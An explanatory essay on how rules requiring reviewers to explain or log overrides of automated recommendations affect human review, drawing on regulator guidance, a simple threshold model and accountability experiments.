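# How rules on explaining and recording overrides affect human review of automated recommendations

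## What justification and recording rules ask of a reviewer

Public bodies, hospitals and companies use software that proposes decisions about people, which an employee can accept or reject. Many of these organizations require employees to give a reason when they reject a proposal, or have the software record the rejection in a log that managers can read. These rules make decisions easier to trace. They also make it harder to disagree with the software than to agree, which may change how often employees disagree and whether they do so in the right cases.

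In an invented benefits office, a caseworker opens an application for housing support. An automated system has compared the applicant's declared income with tax data, found a gap and recommended a refusal. The caseworker knows that the tax data cover last year and that the applicant's employer closed in March. If she accepts the recommendation, she clicks once and the next file appears. If she rejects it, she has to fill in a form, picking one of six reasons, writing a few sentences and entering her staff number. At the end of the month, her team leader receives a list of all rejected recommendations, with the caseworkers' names. The form takes about five minutes, and thirty files are waiting.

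When the facts are this clear, she will probably fill in the form. The requirement matters more when she only suspects a mistake and would have to make a phone call to confirm it.

### Terms

The proposed refusal is a *recommendation*, as is a score, category or alert that a person then uses to make a decision. The caseworker is the *reviewer*, a role that a judge, nurse or recruiter could also have. Departing from the recommendation is an *override* (also called a "deviation" or "departure"), and the *override rate* is the share of recommendations that reviewers override. Her knowledge of the employer is *private information*, meaning relevant facts that the reviewer has and the system lacks.

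A *justification requirement* is a rule that the reviewer must give reasons for a decision. The benefits office has a *one-sided* requirement, because the reviewer has to explain only overrides. A *two-sided* requirement would make her explain acceptances too. The team leader's list is a *deviation record*, a log of overrides that usually includes the reviewer's name and sometimes her reasons. An office can keep such a record without requiring any explanation, and just knowing that it exists may be enough to affect the reviewer.

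*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) names four conditions that a person needs to meet to oversee a system effectively: the power to change the result, sufficient knowledge of the situation, control over one's own actions, and intentions that fit the role. The form doesn't change the caseworker's power or knowledge, but it affects whether she is willing to use them.

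### The five parts of a rule

Rules that require reviewers to justify overrides can differ in which decisions the reviewer must explain, what form the explanation must take, who reads it, what consequences it has for the reviewer, and whether it has any for the system.

The benefits office requires reasons only when a reviewer disagrees with the recommendation, and the UK immigration tool IPIC works in much the same way. Regulators' guidance often covers more. *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), advises organisations to log reviewers' decisions, including overrides, and the considerations behind them. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft, says reviewers should be able to justify accepting a recommendation as well as rejecting it. The authority issued its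 guidelines later that year, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025). If both decisions require reasons, reviewers can't avoid the form by agreeing. But they also have more to write, and a caseworker with thirty files may end up pasting the same sentence into all of them.

How much information an explanation can carry depends on its form. A *coded reason* is one that the reviewer picks from a fixed list. It takes seconds and a manager can count it, but the list holds only the reasons its designers foresaw. A *free-text justification* is in the reviewer's own words, so it can include a reason missing from the list, such as an employer having closed. It takes longer to write, and some kinds of knowledge are harder to put into words than others. The Dutch Data Protection Authority gives the example of an interviewer who thinks a candidate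 lacks leadership qualities, while an algorithm has rated the candidate a 9 based on the cover letter. The interviewer's judgment may be sound, but it is harder to put into words than a score. A requirement to write reasons is therefore a greater burden for overrides based on experience than for those based on a document the reviewer can point to.

The explanation may go to a manager, an auditor, a court, the person whose case it is, or the engineers who maintain the system, or nobody may read it. An *accountable justification* is a free-text justification that colleagues can see, such as one in a patient's record. Writing the same sentence can feel like informing a colleague or defending oneself, depending on who will read it.

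The consequences a reviewer faces depend partly on whether managers judge her on how she decided (*process accountability*) or on how the decision turned out (*outcome accountability*). Reviewers may decline to override for fear of the consequences, particularly if the recommendation later proves correct, according to *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) from the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. This is a fear about outcomes, because even a careful override on good grounds can turn out badly. The same difficulty appears in a draft from the Dutch Data Protection Authority, which says that an organisation should not punish a reviewer for a mistake, but adds that this does not mean incorrect decisions should have no consequences. Process accountability offers one way to reconcile the two statements, though the draft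 does not explicitly say so.

Finally, the explanation may lead to a change in the system. In the benefits office, somebody could notice that reviewers cite outdated tax data in a third of all overrides, and fix the data feed. The Dutch Data Protection Authority asks organisations whether they adjust the algorithm after feedback from reviewers. But the ICO warns that inappropriate actions by reviewers can corrupt an AI system and introduce errors. An organisation that retrains its system on every override, without checking which ones were right, trains it on the reviewers' mistakes as well as their corrections.

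Which decisions a reviewer must explain, in what form and for whom all depend on why the organisation wants the explanations. It may want to police reviewers, by making each departure from the system burdensome and traceable to a named person, or to correct the system, by showing the people who maintain it where it goes wrong.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three layers of oversight. In real-time oversight, a person corrects a single output. In systemic oversight, developers watch many outputs and recalibrate, redesign or retrain the system. Compliance oversight enforces regulations and contracts. An override is an act of real-time oversight. Its record can inform systemic oversight or be used only to appraise the reviewer.

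An organisation may want both uses from one log, but the two can conflict. The Dutch Data Protection Authority notes that monitoring can make reviewers less inclined to question an algorithm openly. If the caseworker expects the team leader to hold the list against her, she may accept a few refusals she doubts, which are the files an engineer would need to see.

### Four possible results

A recommendation is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts or overrides it. This gives four results.

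| | Reviewer accepts | Reviewer overrides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Recommendation is right | Sound acceptance | Wrongful override |
| Recommendation is wrong | Missed error | Caught error |

A good reviewer catches many errors and makes few wrongful overrides. Gaube and colleagues call the ability to do this appropriate reliance, meaning that the person intervenes on erroneous outputs and trusts the system where it works well. Judging whether a decision is right requires a standard. In the benefits case, eligibility law provides one, at least in principle. The standard is less clear in hiring and sentencing, so researchers have to use a later outcome as a proxy for the right answer.

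The override rate adds caught errors and wrongful overrides together, so it cannot distinguish between them. Write *e* for the share of recommendations that are wrong, *c* for the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers override, and *w* for the share of right recommendations that they override. Then

override rate = *e* × *c* + (1 − *e*) × *w*

That is one observed number and three unknowns. Suppose three offices each process 1,000 recommendations and record 20 overrides, a rate of 2%.

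| | Office A | Office B | Office C |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong recommendations | 20 | 100 | 20 |
| Caught errors | 18 | 18 | 2 |
| Wrongful overrides | 2 | 2 | 18 |
| Missed errors | 2 | 82 | 18 |
| Wrong final decisions | 4 | 84 | 36 |

Offices A, B and C have the same override rate, so a manager who looks only at that rate can't tell them apart. Office A has an accurate system and attentive reviewers. Office B has a poor system, and its reviewers let most of the errors through, perhaps because the form deters them from overriding. Office C's reviewers increase the number of wrong decisions from the 20 that the system alone would have produced to 36.

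A high override rate is no easier to interpret than a low one. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in judicial decisions, cites a meta-analysis of 22 observational studies that found frequent overrides, and a study in which only a subset of judges did better than the algorithm. Frequent overrides may also indicate a problem with the software. The EDPS's *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026) treats a system that needs frequent human intervention as deficient in its design and not ready for use. The checklist proposes override frequency as an indicator of how well oversight works, but alongside the error detection rate. The Dutch Data Protection Authority calls a count of rejections only a starting point for further investigation.

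To fill in the table, an organisation has to find out which recommendations were wrong, independently of the reviewer's decision. A deviation record alone is not enough, even if an expert re-examines every entry. That would reveal caught errors and wrongful overrides but not missed errors, because those are among the acceptances that nobody logged. The EDPS checklist suggests sampling decision logs, for instance 10%, across different types of outcome. It also recommends *planted errors*, which are recommendations the organisation knows are wrong and inserts to test whether reviewers catch them. These measure *c* directly, though only for errors that resemble the planted ones.

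*A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) used a risk-scoring tool's mistakes to study how workers who screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline respond to its scores. The workers were less likely to follow the tool when the displayed score was an incorrect estimate of the risk, even where an override needed a supervisor's approval. Requiring approval therefore need not stop reviewers from telling good recommendations from bad ones. The study does not show how many more errors the same workers would have caught without the approval step.

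### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Missed errors and wrongful overrides each have a familiar psychological explanation. For missed errors, it is *automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. Sterz and colleagues quote an older definition, in which people use the automated result "as a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The 2025 EDPS report describes an experiment from the journal *Radiology* in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms alongside an AI system's suggested classifications. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists.

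Automation bias and deterrence both show up in the log as acceptances. A caseworker with automation bias never checks the date of the tax data, while a deterred caseworker checks it, sees the problem and accepts anyway because the form is long or the team leader is strict. Training and a better display might help the first caseworker but would do little for the second, who already knows that the recommendation is wrong. A two-sided requirement could conceivably help both, by making the reviewer look for a reason before she agrees and by removing the reward for agreeing.

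*Algorithm aversion* is the opposite tendency, an unwarranted rejection of algorithms that perform better than the person does. It is strongest after people have seen an algorithm make a mistake, even if they have also seen that it makes fewer than humans do. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey asked 288 people to forecast real school students' rankings on a mathematics test. Participants could use a statistical model, and knew that its forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Of those who had to use the model's forecasts unchanged or not at all, 32% chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles. Those who chose the adjustable model changed its forecasts by less than 5 percentiles on average. Participants with some freedom to adjust also forecast more accurately than those who had none.

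This complicates the case for making overrides difficult. Some freedom to depart from a system seems to make people more willing to use it, so a rule that discourages every departure might reduce that willingness. The comparison is loose, because the participants could decline to use the model, while the caseworker cannot switch hers off.

A serious argument for friction remains. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) finds that both laypeople and public servants tend to override algorithms in harmful ways. If reviewers at the benefits office do the same, a form that discourages overrides could improve decisions, provided it prevents more harm from wrongful overrides than it adds through missed errors. Evidence is needed to establish whether real rules have this effect.

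Different kinds of evidence answer different parts of the question. A formal model can show how the effort of explaining should change when a reviewer overrides, given assumptions about her goals. Laboratory experiments can isolate the effect of having to explain, but they usually involve low stakes and people who are not doing their own jobs. Clinical trials test written justification on doctors at work, but cover only that profession. Software logs hold the reasons reviewers enter, which may not be their actual reasons. Case reports describe how a rule operates in a particular office but seldom separate its effects from those of workload or management pressure. Court and hiring data allow researchers to judge the quality of many overrides when a later outcome shows who was right. Legal texts establish what organisations must record, but not how reviewers respond.

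## A model of how the cost of explaining changes overrides

A small model can help predict what the caseworker does when she only suspects that a recommendation is wrong. The numbers below are invented to show how the factors in her decision combine, and are not estimates of the size of the effect in any real office.

### The threshold for an override

Let *p* be the probability, by the reviewer's own estimate, that the recommendation is wrong. Compared with accepting, a correct override gains her *B* and a mistaken one loses her *L*. Every override also costs her *c*, the cost of explaining it, which includes the minutes spent on the form and any discomfort at appearing on the team leader's list. The expected value of overriding is

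*p* × *B* − (1 − *p*) × *L* − *c*

She overrides when this is positive, which means when

*p* > (*L* + *c*) / (*B* + *L*)

Suppose *B* and *L* are both 10. Without a form, *c* is 0 and the threshold is 0.5, so she overrides whenever she thinks the recommendation is more likely wrong than right. If having to explain raises *c* to 4, the threshold rises to 0.7.

The cost raises the threshold by *c* / (*B* + *L*), so the same form raises it less when more is at stake. With *B* and *L* at 100, the threshold would be only 0.52. The threshold depends on the stakes as the reviewer feels them, however. An applicant could lose his home because of a wrong refusal, while the caseworker might only have an awkward phone call. If *B* and *L* are only 3 for her, the threshold is 7/6, which is higher than any probability can be. Whenever *c* is larger than *B*, the reviewer lets a mistake stand even if she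 is certain of it.

The cost also varies from case to case. An override based on a letter from the employer might cost 2 to explain, and one based on how the applicant answered questions might cost 6. The thresholds are then 0.6 and 0.8, so a reviewer who is 75% sure in both cases overrides only in the case with the letter. The overrides that reviewers still make under the rule are therefore partly the ones that are easy to explain, which may not be the ones most likely to be right.

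### A thousand cases

To see how the higher threshold affects results, suppose the reviewer sorts 1,000 recommendations by how much she doubts them. *B* and *L* are again 10, and for now her estimates match the true error rates.

| Cases | *p* | Expected errors | Decision if *c* = 0 | Decision if *c* = 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 0.9 | 36 | Override | Override |
| 60 | 0.6 | 36 | Override | Accept |
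| 100 | 0.3 | 30 | Accept | Accept |
| 800 | 0.01 | 8 | Accept | Accept |

The system makes 110 errors in all. Without a cost of explaining, the reviewer overrides 100 recommendations, fixing 72 errors and spoiling 28 correct decisions, for a net gain of 44. With the cost, she overrides 40, fixing 36 errors and spoiling 4 correct decisions, for a net gain of 32.

The rule raises the number of wrong final decisions from 66 to 78, because most of the 60 overrides that the reviewer dropped were right. Those 60 were less reliable than the 40 she kept, so the share of correct overrides rises from 72% to 90%. A manager who reads the deviation record would see that increase and might conclude that the rule had improved the reviewer's judgment.

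Suppose the reviewer is overconfident. She still estimates that each recommendation in the second group has a 0.6 chance of being wrong, but only 0.3 of them are. The group's 60 cases then contain 18 errors instead of 36, and there are 92 errors overall.

| Reviewer | *c* | Overrides | Errors fixed | Correct decisions spoiled | Net gain | Wrong final decisions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
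| Accurate | 0 | 100 | 72 | 28 | 44 | 66 |
| Accurate | 4 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 78 |
| Overconfident | 0 | 100 | 54 | 46 | 8 | 84 |
| Overconfident | 4 | 40 | 36 | 4 | 32 | 60 |

For the overconfident reviewer, the same form raises the net gain from 8 to 32. This is because it happens to deter her from overriding in the group where her judgment is poor, not because it improves her judgment.

Whether the rule helps therefore depends on how often the recommendation is wrong in the cases that reviewers doubt but no longer override. If wrongly accepting a recommendation is as serious as wrongly overriding one, the rule does harm when that rate is above 0.5 and good when it is below. An office can't learn the rate from the deviation record, because under the rule both reviewers log 40 overrides, 90% of them correct. It would have to examine accepted cases, or compare results with and without the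 rule. The evidence already mentioned, from Green's review and the child maltreatment hotline, is mixed.

### Explaining acceptances, or rewarding catches

The threshold moves because only overriding carries the cost *c*. If accepting carries it too, the reviewer bears a cost of 4 whatever she does, so the cost cancels out of the comparison and the threshold returns to *L* / (*B* + *L*), or 0.5. This is the argument for requiring an explanation for both choices. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends such a requirement as a remedy for rubber-stamping, together with audits of a sample of agreements and a guarantee that overriding won't harm a reviewer's career.

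The two-sided rule takes much more time. At five minutes per form, it takes more than 83 hours per 1,000 cases, while the one-sided rule takes 3 hours and 20 minutes because the reviewer explains only 40 overrides. For the accurate reviewer, the extra writing recovers 12 correct decisions.

Requiring reasons for acceptances too may not restore even those overrides, because the two costs cancel only if they are equal. "I agree with the assessment" is quicker to write than a reason for disagreeing, and a reviewer can paste it. If explaining an acceptance costs 1 and explaining an override still costs 4, only the difference of 3 counts, and the threshold is 0.65. The reviewer would still accept the 60 cases at 0.6 and would also fill in 960 forms about acceptances.

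An office could save most of the time spent on explanations by requiring reasons in only one in ten cases, chosen at random, whatever the decision. If accepting and overriding take equal effort to explain, the threshold stays at 0.5 and the reviewer writes about 100 explanations instead of 1,000. But the office loses the reasons for nine overrides in ten, which matters if engineers wanted to learn from them.

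A reward can also offset the cost of explaining. If the reviewer receives *r* for each correct override, the threshold becomes (*L* + *c*) / (*B* + *L* + *r*). With *r* = 8, this is 14/28, or 0.5 again. At that threshold she has an even chance of earning 8, so her expected reward is 4, which equals the cost of explaining.

The reward can be too large. With *r* = 30, the threshold drops to 0.28, and she would start overriding the 100 cases at 0.3, fixing 30 errors but reversing 70 correct decisions. Even a reward of the right size for her would be a mistake for the overconfident reviewer, because it would bring back the 60 overrides that the form had usefully deterred. Any reward also requires someone to establish which overrides were correct.

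### When explaining changes the reviewer's mind

So far the model has treated the form only as a burden. But having to write down why a recommendation is wrong may also change *p*, because the reviewer may look at the file again, notice that her reason is weak, or make a phone call she would otherwise have skipped.

Suppose that preparing an explanation lets the accurate reviewer separate her 60 cases with a 0.6 chance of error into 40 with a chance of 0.85 and 20 with a chance of 0.1. The expected number of errors is still 36, with 34 in the first group and 2 in the second. Even with a threshold of 0.7, she now overrides the 40, fixing 34 errors and reversing 6 correct decisions. Including the 40 obvious cases, her net gain is 60, compared with 44 when there was no form.

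Filling in the form can sharpen a reviewer's judgment only if she starts explaining before she has decided. Under a one-sided rule, a reviewer who regards the form as paperwork sees that a case at 0.6 is below the 0.7 threshold for overriding and accepts the recommendation. She never opens the form, so it can't sharpen her judgment of that case.

A reviewer who expected writing the explanation to help her decide would find it worth writing. In two cases out of three she would end up with a confidence of 0.85, where an override is worth 7 before the cost of explaining. That averages about 4.7 per case, slightly more than the explanation's cost of 4. So the same rule can improve doubtful overrides if reviewers treat the explanation as part of making the decision, or suppress them if reviewers treat it as a report written afterwards.

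A two-sided rule, which requires reasons for acceptances as well as overrides, can do more good by prompting the reviewer to check files than by changing her threshold for overriding. The 900 cases she accepts even without a form include 38 errors, and 30 of these are among the 100 files with a 0.3 chance of error. A rule that applies only to overrides gives her no reason to check those files. If having to justify acceptance made her check them and she found 20 with a 0.9 chance of error, overriding those 20 would fix 18 errors and spoil 2 correct decisions.

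The model assumes that thinking harder brings the reviewer's estimates closer to the truth, but it could instead make her better at defending her first impression. If writing a paragraph raises an overconfident reviewer's estimate from 0.6 to 0.8 while the true rate stays at 0.3, her estimate clears the threshold and she makes the bad overrides after all. The model can't show which of these happens, but experiments on accountability test it.

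### When the recommendation becomes a default

*Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) analyzes a related problem in which the recommendation acts as a default that carries a penalty for departing from it. A designer chooses how an algorithm turns its information into a recommendation. A decision-maker who also has private information sees the recommendation and picks a safe or a risky action. In one example, a judge decides on bail. Jailing the defendant is safe, and releasing him is risky because he may commit a crime or fail to appear.

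The designer and the judge agree on how bad each kind of mistake is. But the judge suffers an additional loss, *D*, if she overrides the recommendation and turns out to be wrong. This changes the threshold to (*L* + *D*) / (*B* + *L* + *D*). If *B*, *L* and *D* are all 10, she must be 67% sure that the recommendation is wrong before she overrides it.

Unlike *c*, this cost arises only when an override fails, so it models outcome accountability and the fear that the European Data Protection Supervisor described. The threshold stays below 1 however large *D* becomes, so a judge who is certain still overrides.

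McLaughlin and Spiess also consider a flat cost for any departure from the recommendation, which gives a threshold of the same form as the one in the illustration. They note that a decision-maker facing this cost may follow advice she knows to be wrong. They consider a flat cost less realistic for the settings they have in mind, but say it fits cases where a designer imposes a cost on every departure, as a compulsory form does.

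The additional loss has two possible sources, one of which is institutional. A doctor whose patient comes to harm has more to explain if she went against recommended practice, and a manager can more easily defend a bad hire if the algorithm also favored the candidate. The penalties are often lopsided, too. A judge who releases someone against advice may see him reoffend, but nobody observes what a jailed defendant would have done if released. A log that treats overrides to release and overrides to jail identically could therefore still discourage mainly the overrides to release.

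The other source is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If the recommendation sets the reference point, a failed override feels like a loss and a successful one like a gain. A reviewer who counts losses double behaves as if *D* equaled *L*, so her threshold is 67% even with no form, log or strict manager. Abolishing the form would lower her threshold, but not to 50%.

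In the model, decision-makers follow recommendations more often as the additional loss grows, and in the extreme they override only when they are sure. Their overrides almost never fail, but their decisions overall get worse or stay the same, because they no longer act on much of what they privately know. The thousand-case example shows the same pattern for an accurate reviewer.

The second result is that giving a recommendation can be worse than giving none when the algorithm has much less information than the decision-maker and she is very reluctant to contradict it. Without the additional loss, a recommendation that she interprets correctly never makes her decisions worse on average.

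These conclusions assume that the decision-maker uses her information well and wants what the designer wants. McLaughlin and Spiess acknowledge that reluctance to override may improve decisions if the decision-maker and the designer disagree about how serious mistakes are. The overconfident caseworker is a similar exception, though the problem is her beliefs rather than her aims.

### Changing the recommendation instead of the rule

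The paper's remedies change the algorithm's output and leave the reviewer's incentives as they are. If reviewers are too reluctant to contradict one of two recommendations, the algorithm should give that one less often. It can also output "don't know" when its prediction is uncertain, so that the reviewer has no default to contradict.

An example from the paper shows how much this could matter. The human and the algorithm each receive a number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The outcome is bad if the two numbers add up to 1 or more. The algorithm recommends the safe action when its number is above some cutoff. The paper uses formulas and diagrams; the percentages below follow from its assumptions if both kinds of mistake are equally bad. "Extreme reluctance" means that the human never takes the risky action when the algorithm recommends the safe one.

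| What the human receives | Wrong decisions, no reluctance | Wrong decisions, extreme reluctance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No recommendation | 25% | 25% |
| "Safe" or "risky", cutoff at 1/2 | 12.5% | 18.75% |
| "Safe" or "risky", best cutoff | 12.5% | 16.7% |
| "Safe", "risky" or "don't know", best cutoffs | 8.3% | 10% |

Reluctance halves the benefit of an ordinary recommendation. Raising the cutoff from 1/2 to 2/3, so that the algorithm recommends the safe action less often, recovers some of the loss. Adding a third option, "don't know", recovers much more, and the algorithm then recommends the safe action only when its number is above 0.8. The third option would help any decision-maker because it conveys more information, but it helps a reluctant one most.

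Many systems show a risk score with no explicit recommendation, but a reviewer may still read a high score as an instruction. For such systems, McLaughlin and Spiess suggest withholding scores in the middle of the range, where they give little indication of which action is right. This would do nothing but harm to a reviewer who felt no pressure to follow the score, because it takes away information. But a reviewer who is reluctant to depart from the score can gain more from being free to use her own knowledge than she loses by not seeing it.

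Both remedies assume that she feels no additional loss for a mistake made after the algorithm withheld a recommendation. That seems plausible if managers look only at overrides, but less so if they start asking why she took a risk on a case without a recommendation.

*Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) tests a related idea in an online hiring game with 1,083 participants. Each participant made 25 decisions about invented applicants and could win a $2 bonus if a randomly chosen decision was correct. Participants saw the role each applicant wanted, while the algorithm had only the applicant's personality type. Participants knew that everyone who applied for an engineering role was a good hire. For sales and communications, the role was a weak guide to whether an applicant was a good hire, and the algorithm's information was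 useful.

Without a recommendation, participants decided correctly 69.5% of the time. Recommendations from an algorithm designed to make the best predictions on its own raised this to 76.2%, about what the algorithm could have achieved alone. Three other algorithms, which took participants' knowledge into account, raised it to between 78.8% and 81.6%. The best of these disregarded engineers and gave the advice that was right for the other two roles, which left participants to overrule it when an engineer came up.

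Participants overrode this algorithm in 25.6% of cases, compared with 19.7% for the purely predictive one, and they made better decisions with it. Nobody in the experiment had to explain an override, so it doesn't measure the effect of requiring a justification. But it suggests that such a requirement could do damage, because people using the best algorithm would have had to fill out a form for exactly the decisions the designers were counting on them to make.

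### What these models leave out

In the illustration, the reviewer can only explain an override or accept the recommendation. Real reviewers can also choose the first reason on the list, copy last week's explanation, or ask a colleague to take the case. Pasting a sentence might reduce *c* from 4 to 1 and the threshold from 0.7 to 0.55, which would bring back the 60 overrides but fill the record with reasons an engineer can't learn anything from.

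A reviewer is also unlikely to have an exact probability in mind. She may not know how the system produces its recommendations and so misinterpret them, which McLaughlin and Spiess name as an extension to their model. Her cost of explaining probably rises during the day as files pile up, so that she accepts a recommendation at four o'clock that she would have questioned at ten. In their later paper, McLaughlin and Spiess point out that a two-way choice doesn't record effort or timing. If a caseworker calls the applicant before accepting a refusal, for example, a record of "accept" or "override" doesn't show the call.

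The models also treat each case as separate, although overrides can affect later recommendations. The reviewer's *B* includes what she gains from correcting one file, but not the benefit to later applicants if an engineer reads her explanation and replaces the outdated tax data. She therefore has too little reason to write the explanation, even when her judgment about the single case is sound. In the thousand-case example, the form also means that the engineer can find in the log the 36 errors that were obvious to the reviewer, but not the 36 that she only suspected.

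## Laboratory experiments on being held to account

In the model, writing an explanation could make a reviewer's estimate more accurate or make her better at defending a poor one. Psychologists ran experiments on this question for decades before anyone asked it about AI. Most tested accountability in general, with participants expecting to justify their judgments to somebody whatever they decided. Few experiments test the narrower case of a rule that applies only to overrides.

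### When accountability improves thinking

Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed this research and found that accountability can weaken a bias, have no effect on it or make it worse, depending on how it is arranged. People think harder and more self-critically if they learn before forming an opinion that they will have to justify it. It also helps if they don't know what their audience thinks, and if the audience cares how they reached the judgment rather than which judgment they reached. People who know the audience's view tend to drift towards it. Those who learn only after committing themselves that they will have to justify a decision tend to spend their effort defending it.

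By these standards, the form in the benefits office looks weak. The caseworker knows about it in advance, which helps. But she can guess her team leader's view, because an office that asks for reasons only when she disagrees with the recommendation seems to expect her to agree. She also writes her explanation after making up her mind. Requiring reasons for agreement too would at least hide the office's preference better.

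Tetlock and Mellers, in *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, apply the same research to intelligence analysts. They cite experiments in which people held to account gave better-calibrated probabilities and took evidence against their own hypothesis more seriously. In other experiments, people held to account stuck more firmly with failing investments, paid more attention to nearly irrelevant cues, and avoided risk and ambiguity. Avoiding ambiguity matters for overrides because a reviewer who only suspects a mistake is in an ambiguous position and can escape it by accepting the recommendation.

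Process and outcome accountability both have drawbacks. Tetlock and Mellers describe the worry that analysts who answer for outcomes they can't control will move towards the consensus, reasoning that they can't all be fired. Reviewers could similarly protect themselves from blame by following the software. Process accountability can become a ritual in which analysts focus on looking rigorous to their superiors.

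Tetlock and Mellers also imagine three forecasters who are equally good at telling countries that are building nuclear weapons from countries that aren't, but who need different amounts of evidence before raising an alarm. Accountability can change how much evidence a person needs without making her better at telling the cases apart. In the model, this is the difference between a higher threshold and a better estimate of *p*. Experiments can distinguish the two only if the researchers know which recommendations were wrong.

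### Students and pilots with an automated aid

In the 1990s the psychologist Linda Skitka and her colleagues ran such experiments with planted errors. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes the group's simulated flight task, in which eighty students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching gauges and a map. Some also had a computerised aid that announced events and told them which button to press. These students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map never were. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

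Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six unannounced events (omission errors), compared with 0.18 for students who had no aid and had to watch the gauges themselves. They also followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong instructions (commission errors, which the benefits office would call missed errors), and 23.1% of them followed all six. The aid was still worth having, because students with it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

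Nobody in that experiment had to answer for their performance. *Accountability and Automation Bias* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 2000) added accountability and looked at both kinds of error. Participants showed less automation bias when the researchers held them accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Either kind of accountability gives a person a reason to check the gauges before pressing the button, whereas accountability for overrides alone would not.

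The result only partly held for professionals. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues tested pilots of computerised aircraft in simulated flights where they could make the same two errors. Imposing accountability on the pilots made no significant difference, but those who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, an account of parallel experiments from the same research programme, describes this link between feeling accountable and checking in both students and commercial pilots.

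The researchers didn't assign pilots to feel accountable, so the result doesn't show that organisations should make reviewers feel that way. Conscientiousness may lead a pilot both to feel accountable and to check her instruments, in which case the feeling need not cause the checking. Pilots also answer for their passengers' safety every working day, so an experimenter's instruction may have added little to what they already felt.

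Later experiments on accountability with automation are small. In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 undergraduates identified friends and enemies in a simulated combat task, using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Students with the less reliable aid made more identification errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were held accountable. If the students were divided evenly, each of the four groups had 13 people. In *Accountability Increases Resource Sharing*, León, Chiou and Wilkins had 40 people manage resources with an AI agent and told half of them to expect to justify their strategy. The accountable half shared more, which is a change in cooperation rather than in error-catching. In a thesis on accountability and automation, Wilkins notes that the subject has attracted little research.

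### A rule that applies only to changes

Goodwin (2000) tested something much closer to the caseworker's form. He studied forecasting when a special event, such as a sales promotion, disturbs a regular pattern. The statistical method doesn't account for the event, so a forecaster who knows about it should use that information. Earlier research had found that forecasters made unnecessary changes to reliable statistical forecasts and ignored others that would have been an ideal starting point for an adjustment.

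Goodwin compared three ways to improve forecasters' use of statistical forecasts. In the first, the statistical forecast was the default and the forecaster had to explicitly request a change. In the second, the forecaster had to record a reason for any change. In the third, the forecaster was asked for the size of the adjustment (say, "add 20 units") instead of a new forecast. The first two led forecasters to make better use of the statistical forecasts and improved accuracy. The third was less successful.

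The second remedy is a one-sided justification requirement, and here it improved decisions. Accuracy rose on average, so the gains from fewer or better changes outweighed any losses from discouraging useful ones. In the model's terms, Goodwin's forecasters resemble the overconfident reviewer, who did better once the form discouraged her from making changes. Some good adjustments may still have been lost, and in an office those might be the cases that matter most to the people affected.

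The first remedy worked without requiring a reason. Part of the benefit of a justification requirement may therefore come from the extra step rather than the writing. If so, an organisation could get that part from a confirmation button, which takes a reviewer seconds instead of five minutes.

Whether such friction helps depends on how good people's changes are without it. Fildes and Goodwin, in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, documented excessive adjustment of statistical forecasts in four companies, so the problem also occurs outside laboratories. Sele and Chugunova, in *Putting a Human in the Loop*, had 292 students at ETH Zurich predict how well other people had done on a mathematics test. The students could freely adjust the advice they received, which was off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. Their adjustments made the final predictions less accurate. The students were also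 less likely to adjust the advice when its error was large than when it was small, and when they did adjust the worst advice, they tended to change it less.

With reviewers like these, a rule that discouraged every adjustment would have raised accuracy. But the students had only a short profile of each person and knew nothing comparable to the closure of an applicant's employer, so they had little basis for improving on the advice. Goodwin's forecasters did have special events to take into account, so his result is more encouraging for a justification rule.

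### Pressure to justify a number

*Differences in Algorithm Reliance for Operating and Reporting Decisions* (Aghazadeh, Lambert and Ulla, 2023) examines how the pressure to justify a judgment affects reliance on an algorithm. Participants imagined owning a house and estimated its value. Some needed the figure to decide whether to sell (an operating decision), and others had to report it on an application for a small business loan (a reporting decision). The researchers expected the reporting decision to create more pressure because an outsider would review the figure.

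Each participant made a first estimate, saw advice from either an algorithm or a human estate agent, and then gave a final estimate. Some of them also saw the adviser's accuracy rate, which was high but imperfect. The researchers measured how far participants moved towards the advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Someone who starts at $300,000, sees advice of $340,000 and ends at $330,000 has moved three quarters of the way toward the advice, so the weight is 0.75.

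When participants saw no accuracy rate, they relied more on the algorithm for the reporting decision than for the operating decision. Aghazadeh and her colleagues had not predicted this. They suggest that people who expect scrutiny want to look objective and see algorithms as objective. They tested this idea in a supplementary experiment in which some participants aimed to be objective and others aimed to be accurate. Those aiming for objectivity preferred the algorithm to the human adviser more strongly than those aiming for accuracy did.

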